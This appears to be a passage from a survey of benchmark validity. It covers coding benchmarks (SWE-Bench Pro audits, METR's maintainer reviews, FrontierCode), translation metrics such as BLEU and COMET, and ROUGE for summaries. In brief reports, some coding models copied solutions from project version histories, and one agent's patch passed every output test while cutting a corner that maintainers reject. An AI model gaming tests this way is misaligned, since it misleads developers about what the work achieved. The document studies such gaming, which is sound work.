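SWE-Bench Pro uses longer tasks from different repositories but builds them in much the same way. On its 731 public tasks, leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the repository, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced engineers assessed each task, forming their own view before reading the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall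 estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, in which 15–24% of the tasks were classed as unsolvable.

OpenAI describes four main kinds of fault. Three of them mostly cause good patches to fail, and one lets bad patches pass.

| Fault | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of implementation that the description leaves open | Good patches fail |
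| Underspecified description | The tests check requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer | Good patches fail |
| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the description fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. By the engineers' labels, the other faults affect roughly a quarter of the tasks. If those tasks were impossible, no model could have scored much above 75%, but the best pass rate was already 80.3%, so some models must have passed tests that the engineers considered unfair. They may have guessed the right names from the project's conventions or known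 the reference. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

### Would a maintainer merge a patch that passes?

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the successes instead. In its study, published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues from their own projects. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

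The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. For the main results, they reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

Maintainers do not always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years earlier. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged, again without identifying them. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

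After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23% of all patches, or 33% after adjustment. METR also used a more generous criterion, counting every test-passing patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the agents' scores were still roughly half their test pass rate.

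The adjusted gap depends heavily on the human baseline, which is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The baseline's 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. If the true baseline were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, which is still large.

### Why maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches did not solve the problem, and some solved it but broke other code, yet both kinds had passed the tests. Other patches worked but were poorly written, for example, verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests were never meant to check code quality, although it matters to maintainers.

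The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only a matter of code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which matters for the ranking. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time:

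| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5 ranks second by tests and ties for last by maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length and the calculation extrapolates beyond them. The difference in level between the two measures is much more reliable than the order of the models in the middle.

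The evidence on progress over time is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at release. On scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

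### How far METR's result extends

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to the maintainer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style and conventions. METR thinks the gap partly explains why AI tools slowed experienced developers down in its early-2025 trial.

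The reviews differed from normal ones in other ways. The maintainers could not use the automatic checks their projects run on pull requests, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier for the agents. The study covers one benchmark, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the 24 points should not be applied to current agents.

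One of METR's findings is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audits. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's engineers found unfair tests in more than half of the tasks that o3 often failed. This may be partly because OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject working code, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch. METR's sample was also small, not randomly chosen, and drawn from three projects, so it can't show that wrongful failures are rare.

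### Merge decisions in ordinary projects

Agents submit many pull requests to real projects, and the record of which ones were merged is public. Using this record is cheaper than paying maintainers to review patches, but merge decisions depend on more than code quality. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared pull requests meant to make software faster and found that projects merged 57% of those from agents and 65% of those from people. The median time to merge was 0.03 hours, or just under two minutes, for agent requests and 2.65 hours for human ones. Two minutes is too short for a careful review, so many of these merges are probably weak evidence of whether the code would have passed one.

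Rejections are also ambiguous, because they may not reflect the quality of the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug-fix pull requests from five coding agents. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among the unmerged requests, but so were workflow and timing problems. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers closed requests because they opposed AI contributions or because the code looked AI-written. Maintainers closed most of the requests in that study without comment or review. METR's maintainers did not know who had written a patch, so their decisions are better evidence about the code itself.

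### FrontierCode: grading for mergeability

FrontierCode is an attempt to build maintainers' standards into an automatic grader. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026 and a harder version, FrontierCode 2.0, in October. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version's grading method, which version 2.0 largely keeps. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each, and turned their judgment into a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. The rest concern matters such as readability, where a failure would not necessarily stop a merge.

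Score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise the weight of the criteria it meets ÷ the weight of all criteria

The grader runs ordinary tests along with the project's own build and style checks. It adds four methods that address weaknesses of SWE-bench:

- A language model can edit the tests to fit the names and error messages that the agent chose, before the grader runs them. In the pylint case, this would let a patch pass without a function called get_annotation.
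- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes there has not captured the problem.
- Limits on which files a patch may change, and by how much, catch edits that have nothing to do with the task.
- A model judge compares the patch with a written standard, for example on whether it follows the project's conventions.

In one task, the agent had to add a function for printing warnings to a C++ program and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so no test of the program's output could fail this patch. It still fails a blocker, because a later change to the function might affect only the first line of each warning.

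The maintainer's objection is about future work on the code, which is a real outcome even though no current test can detect it. But such a judgment also depends on one person's idea of a good solution, and another maintainer might have accepted the patch. After all, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

### How Cognition checked the grader

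Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, and Devin looked for further loopholes. The author also wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to make sure it passed. To check that scores spread out, the author wrote four more solutions of varying quality. A Cognition researcher then reviewed every task.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes stricter audits of the references. In 80% of its tasks, the reference now differs from the patch the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. The new version also has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

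Lu and colleagues analyzed agents' trajectories and report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro. They describe this as a reduction in false positives in one place and in all misclassifications in another. They report no blind trial like METR's, in which other maintainers decide whether to merge patches that the grader has scored. Such a trial would show how often a patch that clears every blocker would be merged. Without one, their claim that FrontierCode measures mergeability depends on the judgment of the people who wrote and reviewed its criteria.

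### Where current models stand

When FrontierCode 2.0 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are average scores, not the share of patches that pass. A patch that fails a blocker gets 0 and no patch gets more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have cleared every blocker.

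The eight models that Cognition compares scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, which put Cognition's own model third among the eight. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scores 23.9% and ranks sixth. Cognition has a conflict of interest in grading its own model, but this result gives no sign that the new version favours SWE-2.

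Agents can also find the reference online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run in that version scores zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, but other internet use is allowed.

A second benchmark with a similar grader gives some idea of how much the scores depend on the choice of tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests written by practising engineers, and its grading also uses blockers and partial credit. Nearly half of the tasks come with control patches, including valid alternatives and lazy or adversarial ones, which the grader has to classify correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The same two models led FrontierCode 2.0 at its release, with scores more than 20 points lower. Both sets of tasks were built to be difficult, so neither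 benchmark's scores estimate how much of an agent's everyday work a maintainer would accept.

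## Machine translation: metric scores against human ratings and downstream tasks

Researchers mostly check translation scores, called metrics, against human ratings. BLEU agreed closely with human ratings in its first check and became the standard measure of progress within a few years. Two later papers explain why that early evidence was weaker than it looked. Researchers have since trained metrics on human ratings and used language models as judges, and some now check metrics against results on a task that depends on the translation instead of against ratings.

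### Why many different sentences get the same BLEU

BLEU gives credit for a matching run of words wherever the run stands in the sentence. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculated how much rearrangement this allows. One of their examples is a machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 tokens, counting punctuation marks, and 10 of its two-word runs occur in the references. Cutting the sentence at every two-word run without a match leaves eight blocks, such as "he was" and "to the American plane". Shuffling the blocks breaks no match, so BLEU cannot fall:

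Orders that score at least as well = (k − b)!

Here k is the number of tokens and b is the number of matched two-word sequences. The example gives 8! = 40,320 orders, one of which begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". For some outputs in a 2005 evaluation, the number of orders exceeded 10⁷³. Words that match nothing in the reference can also be replaced, so "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters" without lowering the score.

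Translation systems do not order phrases at random, so the calculation cannot show how often BLEU misleads in practice. As a translation gets closer to the reference, there are also fewer ways to reorder its blocks without lowering the BLEU score. If every two-word run matches, the whole sentence is one block and there is nothing to reorder.

### Two entries that BLEU underrated

Callison-Burch and colleagues also found real cases of BLEU disagreeing with human ratings when they compared three French-to-English systems. Systran was a commercial rule-based program, and the other two were statistical systems trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament. One was trained on the whole collection and the other on a 64th of it, an amount the researchers chose so that its BLEU score would be close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency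 and for how much of the meaning came through. Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score suggested. The test sentences also came from the Parliament, so the statistical systems had trained on text in the same style as the references, which probably raised their BLEU scores.

The other case comes from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by NIST, the US standards agency. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. To produce it, English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The squared Pearson correlation between BLEU and the human ratings for meaning was 0.14 across all seven entries and 0.87 without this one. The other six were statistical systems of one type, trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU.

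Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems that work alike. They advised against using it to compare systems built in very different ways.

### How one weak system can inflate a correlation

An unusual entry lowered the correlation in the NIST evaluation, but such an entry can also raise it. Suppose five systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and BLEU scores of 31, 29, 30, 29 and 31. Pearson's r is 0, so BLEU doesn't help rank them. Adding a much worse system, with a human score of 50 and a BLEU score of 20, raises r to 0.96, even though BLEU still doesn't help rank the first five.

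Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in the 2019 results of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main annual competition. They identified outliers from the human scores alone:

z = (system's score − median score) ÷ (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They dropped any system with z above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the invented example, the median score is 71.5 and the median distance from it is 1.5, so the sixth system has a z of about −9.7. Medians suit this purpose because one extreme system hardly moves them, though it can shift an average a lot.

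The table shows Pearson's r between metrics and human ratings for translation from English into German. ESIM is a trained neural metric. YiSi-1 compares the translation with the reference, and YiSi-2 compares it with the source.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

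With all the systems included, the metrics look almost equally good. Without the outliers, BLEU is clearly worse than the other metrics that use a reference, and YiSi-2's scores have no relation to the human ratings. Its correlation of 0.92 with all systems included came from giving one very bad system a low score. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowers BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. Removing outliers can also hide a metric's mistakes. Most metrics overrated an outlier among the Gujarati-to-English systems, and removing it raises BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

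WMT's organisers had worried that the correlation between metric scores and human ratings sometimes disappeared among the best few systems. Mathur and colleagues think this may be noise, because r is very unstable over so few systems. For example, among German-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −1 over the four that people ranked highest, but 1 over those ranked second to fifth.

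### What a gain of one or two points is worth

Researchers usually want to know which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also compared 1,362 pairs of systems. When two systems' BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant amount of up to three points on the 100-point scale, the raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Most published papers were reporting gains of one or two points, within that range. At three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality. In half of the pairs whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly, the raters judged one system better.

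Using WMT's 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues calculated that a BLEU difference of 0.87 between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The difference must reach 3.0 before there is an 80% chance that the raters' scores also differ significantly. A significant BLEU difference therefore shows that one system's outputs overlap more with the references, but raters may not be able to detect any difference in quality.

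### Learned metrics against BLEU

Metrics trained on human ratings seemed to be the solution. Mathur and colleagues recommended replacing BLEU with ESIM, along with chrF and YiSi-1. WMT used the title of its 2022 metrics report to urge researchers to stop using BLEU because neural metrics "are better and more robust" (cited in *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, 2026). COMET became one of the best-known metrics trained on human ratings.

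In the 2025 results, BLEU's ranking of systems agreed with human ratings more than COMET's did, despite the claim that COMET ranks systems better. Lavie and colleagues compared each metric with human ratings of around 20 systems per language pair. Averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references, BLEU put 76.7% of system pairs in the same order as the raters, and the 2022 version of COMET put 70.1% in the same order. The figure for GPT-4.1, which judged translations without seeing a reference, was 84.9%.

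WMT's official measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also takes into account how certain each difference between systems is, both in the human ratings and in the metric's scores. The table gives it for all systems, and then for only the systems that developers are unlikely to have tuned to a metric, which are mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | Compares or reads | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned to metrics |
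|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source, translation | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | Translation, reference | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | Translation, reference | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation, reference | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Source, translation | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Control | Source only | 0.509 | 0.495 |

The control does not take the translation as input, so its scores cannot show which system is better. COMETKiwi-22, a learned metric that does not use a reference, was barely more accurate.

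Some developers had trained their systems to score well on COMET or its relatives. When those systems are left out, COMET-22 gains 0.06, which only brings it level with BLEU. Tuning can therefore explain why COMET-22 fell behind, although leaving those systems out also changes the mix in other ways. It does not explain why COMET-22 is still no better than BLEU. COMET-22 learned mainly from ratings of the 2017 to 2019 competitions, and the 2025 test used longer passages, deliberately difficult texts and a wider range of languages. Lavie and colleagues suggest these changes as possible causes without settling on one.

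The case for automatic metrics now rests more on large language models than on COMET. Agreement on 85% of system pairs is useful to a developer who can't pay for human ratings. The competition included both excellent and unusable systems, so agreement would probably be lower among systems of similar quality.

### A system trained on the metrics

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results that replaced the automatic scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs, the automatic ranking averaged five metrics, including a version of COMET and two language models used as judges. It put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of 16 language pairs, but human raters placed that system in the top group in only three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the raters, beating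 or tying every other system in 14 pairs.

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it to raise two scores. One was a larger version of a metric in the automatic ranking, and the other used the same judging method as two more of the ranking's metrics. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this training as a reason for its fall, and they see similar drops among other systems that used metrics in training or to select outputs. The system was still the best of the "constrained" entries, a category for small models with open weights, in 10 language pairs.

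The gap between metrics and raters varied widely by language. Raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's Italian translations 78.7 out of 100, almost the same as Gemini's 79.4. On Japanese it got 79.9 to Gemini's 85.8. On Egyptian Arabic it got 3.2, while GPT-4.1, which was well behind in the automatic ranking, got 77.0. Tuning to metrics is unlikely to fully explain so large a gap. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect the task called for, and a metric that isn't given the target language can easily miss that.

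The automatic ranking also determined which systems the raters saw, about 18 per language pair, so they might never have seen a good system that the metrics underrated. For the next competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge all entries except obviously bad ones.

### How reliable the raters and references are

Human ratings are also only a proxy for the outcome, and their reliability varies. WMT had all raters for a language score the same set of translations. Kocmi and colleagues report that the average correlation between two raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese.

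Raters can penalise something that may not trouble a reader, as happened with translations into Serbian. Serbian speakers switch easily between the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. The task called for Cyrillic, but some systems wrote in Latin letters. A translation researcher who reviewed the results found that raters had marked every word of some of these outputs as an error, and that their scores ranged from 10 to 90. The researcher concluded that two systems might be better than their ratings. Someone who only wants to understand the text could use their output, although a Serbian newspaper printed in Cyrillic could not use it as it stands.

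References have faults too. Professional translators wrote them, but the raters put them in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Lavie and colleagues compared five pairs with highly rated references and three with poorly rated ones. BLEU's agreement with the raters was 0.15 lower on the pairs with poorly rated references, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower. With so few pairs, differences between the languages may explain part of these drops.

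### Language models as judges in 2026

Developers have begun to act on these results. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, argues that two learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer correlate well with human evaluation. It instead scores translations with GPT-5.6 Sol, without references. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the results of WMT's 2026 metrics task, published in October under the title "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

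When a new metric replaces an old one, developers still have an incentive to tune their systems to it. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe a system that generates a pool of translations for each passage, has language models compare them in pairs, and submits the one that wins the most comparisons. If many entrants do this, an automatic ranking by language models may overrate their systems, as earlier rankings overrated systems tuned to COMET.

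References also changed in 2026. Where WMT (2026) supplied references for its metrics task, they were machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected and reviewed. A metric that rewards closeness to such a reference could favour systems whose translations resemble those of the system that produced it.

### When a translation feeds another program

A rating records what somebody thinks of a translation. Moghe and colleagues instead tested whether metrics could predict what happens when a program uses it. They chose three tasks for which English test questions also existed in other languages:

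- A parser turned questions about US flights into database queries. It succeeded if the query returned the right records.
- A question answerer had to find the exact words in a paragraph that answered a question.
- A dialogue tracker kept a record of what a customer wanted, such as a type of food or a place to eat. It succeeded only if the whole record was correct.

Translation systems turned the foreign-language versions into English, and programs trained on English then processed them. The researchers kept only the items that a program had handled correctly in the original English. If the program failed on the translation, they counted this as a breakdown caused by the translation. One example is the request for Jamaican food that became a search for restaurants in Jamaica.

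Nine metrics then scored each translation. For each metric, the researchers used separate data to choose a cut-off, below which it predicted a breakdown. They measured how good these predictions were with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (a × b − c × d) ÷ √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of working translations the metric rates as good, b is the number of broken ones it rates as bad, c is the number of broken ones it rates as good, and d is the number of working ones it rates as bad. MCC is Pearson's r for yes-or-no values.

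MCC is useful when breakdowns are rare. Suppose 90 of 100 translations work, and a metric approves 80 of those but also 7 of the 10 broken ones. It is right 83 times out of 100, but approving everything would be right 90 times. Its MCC is (80 × 3 − 7 × 10) ÷ √(87 × 90 × 10 × 13), or about 0.17.

The real metrics were about as weak. In the table, DA and MQM are two kinds of human rating used in training, and QE marks versions that don't use the reference.

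| Metric | Flight parser | Question answerer | Dialogue tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| BERTScore | 0.205 | 0.127 | 0.071 |
| COMET-DA | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| COMET-MQM | 0.132 | 0.027 | 0.204 |
| UniTE | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |
| COMET-QE-DA | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.094 |
| UniTE-QE | 0.155 | 0.032 | 0.192 |

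Moghe and colleagues call all of these correlations negligible. Training metrics on human ratings clearly helped only for the dialogue tracker. For the flight parser, chrF, a character-based metric, did best. Combining the three best metrics for each task by majority vote hardly helped, which suggests that they make many of the same mistakes.

### Why the metrics missed breakdowns

The translation of one flight request omitted "United Airlines", so the parser could not identify which airline the customer wanted. COMET-DA still gave it a high score of 0.51. It wrongly flagged a correct translation, "Sunday afternoon from Miami to Cleveland", with a score of −0.1. Another translation changed Leicester to "Lester", an error of a few letters that put the wrong place in the dialogue record.

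The researchers examined 50 missed breakdowns and 50 false alarms for each task, using one language per task. The translation had no errors in 49% of false alarms for the parser, 54% for the question answerer and 73% for the dialogue tracker. COMET-DA had often lowered the score for a synonym or paraphrase of the reference.

The tasks also tolerated different errors. Leaving out a polite phrase did not affect dialogue tracking, but bad grammar in a question could cause a wrong answer in question answering. A single quality score cannot reflect these differences. The best chrF threshold also varied, averaging 54 on question answering and 31 on dialogue, so a developer could not reuse one product's threshold in another.

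Some of the errors were caused by the programs rather than the translations. For example, the parser failed on a translation that had "direct" flights where the original English had "nonstop", because the word was unfamiliar to it. The researchers attribute 25% of the parser errors they examined to the program itself, along with 20% of those for the question answerer and 5% for the dialogue tracker. No translation metric could be expected to predict these errors, so the correlations somewhat understate how well the metrics detect bad translations.

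Question answering comes closest to testing whether a reader could learn something from a translation, but a program is an imperfect substitute for a person. According to Moghe and colleagues, the question-answering program could often locate the answer from the surrounding words even when a name in it was mistranslated. A person who needed that name would be misinformed. However, a person can often understand ungrammatical text that misleads a program.

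The nine metrics date from 2022 or earlier, and none is a large language model used as a judge. The 2025 WMT results give some reason to doubt that GPT-4.1 would have solved the problem. When Lavie and colleagues compared translations of the same passage, GPT-4.1's judgments matched the raters' less often (48.9%) than chrF's did (55.4%), and about as often as those of a control given only the translation (49.4%). Newer models may do better.

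A deployed product also has no reference translation for a request that a customer has just typed. Moghe and colleagues tried translating the English output back into the customer's language and comparing it with the original request. BLEU's correlation with breakdowns fell to between 0.003 and 0.05, and COMET-DA's to between 0.07 and 0.09. The second translation adds errors of its own, so a usable first translation can score poorly.

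## Summaries: word overlap against preference, accuracy and usefulness

Writing a summary leaves even more freedom than translating, because the writer also chooses what to include. Even so, ROUGE became the standard score for summaries, which *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) attributes to its high correlation with human ratings in early summarization competitions. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 79% of the summarization papers they surveyed from recent conferences still used it. Other researchers have checked it against readers' preferences, factual accuracy, and how well people can do a task using the summary.

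### Readers preferred the summaries with the lowest ROUGE

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems on news articles. BRIO had two versions, each trained on a large collection of articles with reference summaries, one from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other from the BBC. T0 follows written instructions, but its training had included both collections. The third, a version of GPT-3, received only the article and an instruction to summarize it in three sentences, or in one for the BBC. As far as the researchers knew, it had not been trained on either collection.

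For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, the researchers showed all three summaries to three paid volunteers and asked which summary they would most like to see when browsing the web. For each system, the table gives the share of articles on which a majority chose its summary, with ties allowed, and its ROUGE-L on a 0–100 scale.

| System | ROUGE-L, CNN | Voted best, CNN | ROUGE-L, BBC | Voted best, BBC |
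|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 31.4 | 36% | 41.0 | 20% |
| T0 | 28.5 | 8% | 35.8 | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 58% | 20.6 | 57% |

On the BBC articles, the ranking by readers' votes is the exact reverse of the ranking by ROUGE-L. On CNN, both rankings place BRIO above T0, but GPT-3, the readers' favourite, comes last by ROUGE-L. GPT-3 trails BRIO by 7 ROUGE-L points on CNN and 20 on the BBC, and researchers had generally trusted differences of five points or more.

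The votes and the ROUGE scores come from different articles. GPT-3 might have seen the standard test articles in training, so the researchers collected new ones for the vote and calculated ROUGE on 500 older articles from each collection. Readers also disagreed a lot, with all three choosing GPT-3's summary on fewer than 30% of articles. Length may explain part of the preference. GPT-3's CNN summaries averaged about 68 words and BRIO's about 58, and *DecipherPref* (2023) found that people tend to favour longer news summaries.

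### What the references contained

Both collections took their references from text that news sites had published for other purposes. The CNN references are the bullet points that accompanied each article. The BBC references are the articles' first sentences, which the collection's builders removed from the text to be summarized. A system trained on many pairs of articles and references learns what details and wording the references tend to contain. BRIO's CNN summaries copied heavily from the articles and were full of names, dates and figures. GPT-3 gave a more general overview in its own words, so its summaries matched fewer of the references' words, whether or not readers wanted the missing details.

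A fourth collection, Newsroom, helps separate familiarity with the references from summary quality. T0 was trained on the other three collections and had a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-3 on all of them. On Newsroom, which T0 was not trained on, GPT-3 scored slightly higher, 22.2 to 21.4.

Training on the BBC references also did some harm. When BRIO received articles with the first sentence left in, about 30% of its summaries were very poor. One read "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". BRIO still came last in the vote, even though Goyal and colleagues had replaced such outputs beforehand.

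Many references were also mediocre summaries. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate summaries of 100 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection on a scale from 1 to 5. The references averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while copying the first three sentences of the article scored 4.16 for coherence and 4.14 for relevance. Many references were disjointed because they had been made by joining separate bullet points into a paragraph, and one ended with an invitation to click for more football news. A system that reproduced these references exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score but lower ratings than one that copied the opening of the article.

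### Changing one word

Suppose the reference is "the first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2019", a sentence adapted from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). The table gives the ROUGE recall scores for three possible summaries.

| Summary | Accurate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2019 the FDA licensed the first vaccine for Ebola | Yes | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
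| In 2019 the FDA rejected the first vaccine for Ebola | No | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| The first vaccine for Ebola was rejected by the FDA in 2019 | No | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Changing "licensed" to "rejected" reverses the meaning but leaves all three scores the same, because neither word is in the reference. The third summary is also false, but it scores higher than the accurate one because it keeps the reference's word order. A single wrong word affects the scores less as the reference gets longer, and with a 50-word reference it lowers ROUGE-1 by at most 0.02.

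Pagnoni and colleagues measured how well ROUGE tracks such errors in real output. Annotators checked 2,250 machine-written news summaries against the articles, sentence by sentence, and found at least one factual error in 60% of them. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.12 to 0.14 with ROUGE, depending on the version of ROUGE. The researchers adjusted for differences between systems and collections, so these figures show how well ROUGE separates accurate from inaccurate summaries by the same system. ROUGE-L did best at detecting statements with no basis in the article, which often contain words that the reference lacks. Its correlation was negative for errors about what happened, who was involved, or when and where. Scores designed to measure accuracy were not much better in this test. FactCC, a model trained on artificial mistakes, reached 0.20.

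Two smaller studies found even weaker links between ROUGE and accuracy, none of them statistically significant. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), the correlations of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 with factual errors were between −0.10 and 0.07 on news and dialogue summaries. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), medical trial summaries with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be more accurate.

Correcting errors in a summary can lower its ROUGE score. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a program that replaces names and other details in a summary when the article does not support them. The program changed 13% of one system's summaries of BBC articles. Among the changed summaries, the share that people judged faithful to the article rose from 24% to 60%, with margins of error of 10 to 12 points, while ROUGE-L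 fell from 38.6 to 36.6. The likely cause is that the reference summary is the article's first sentence, which can contain details that appear nowhere else in the article, so a system can gain overlap by guessing them.

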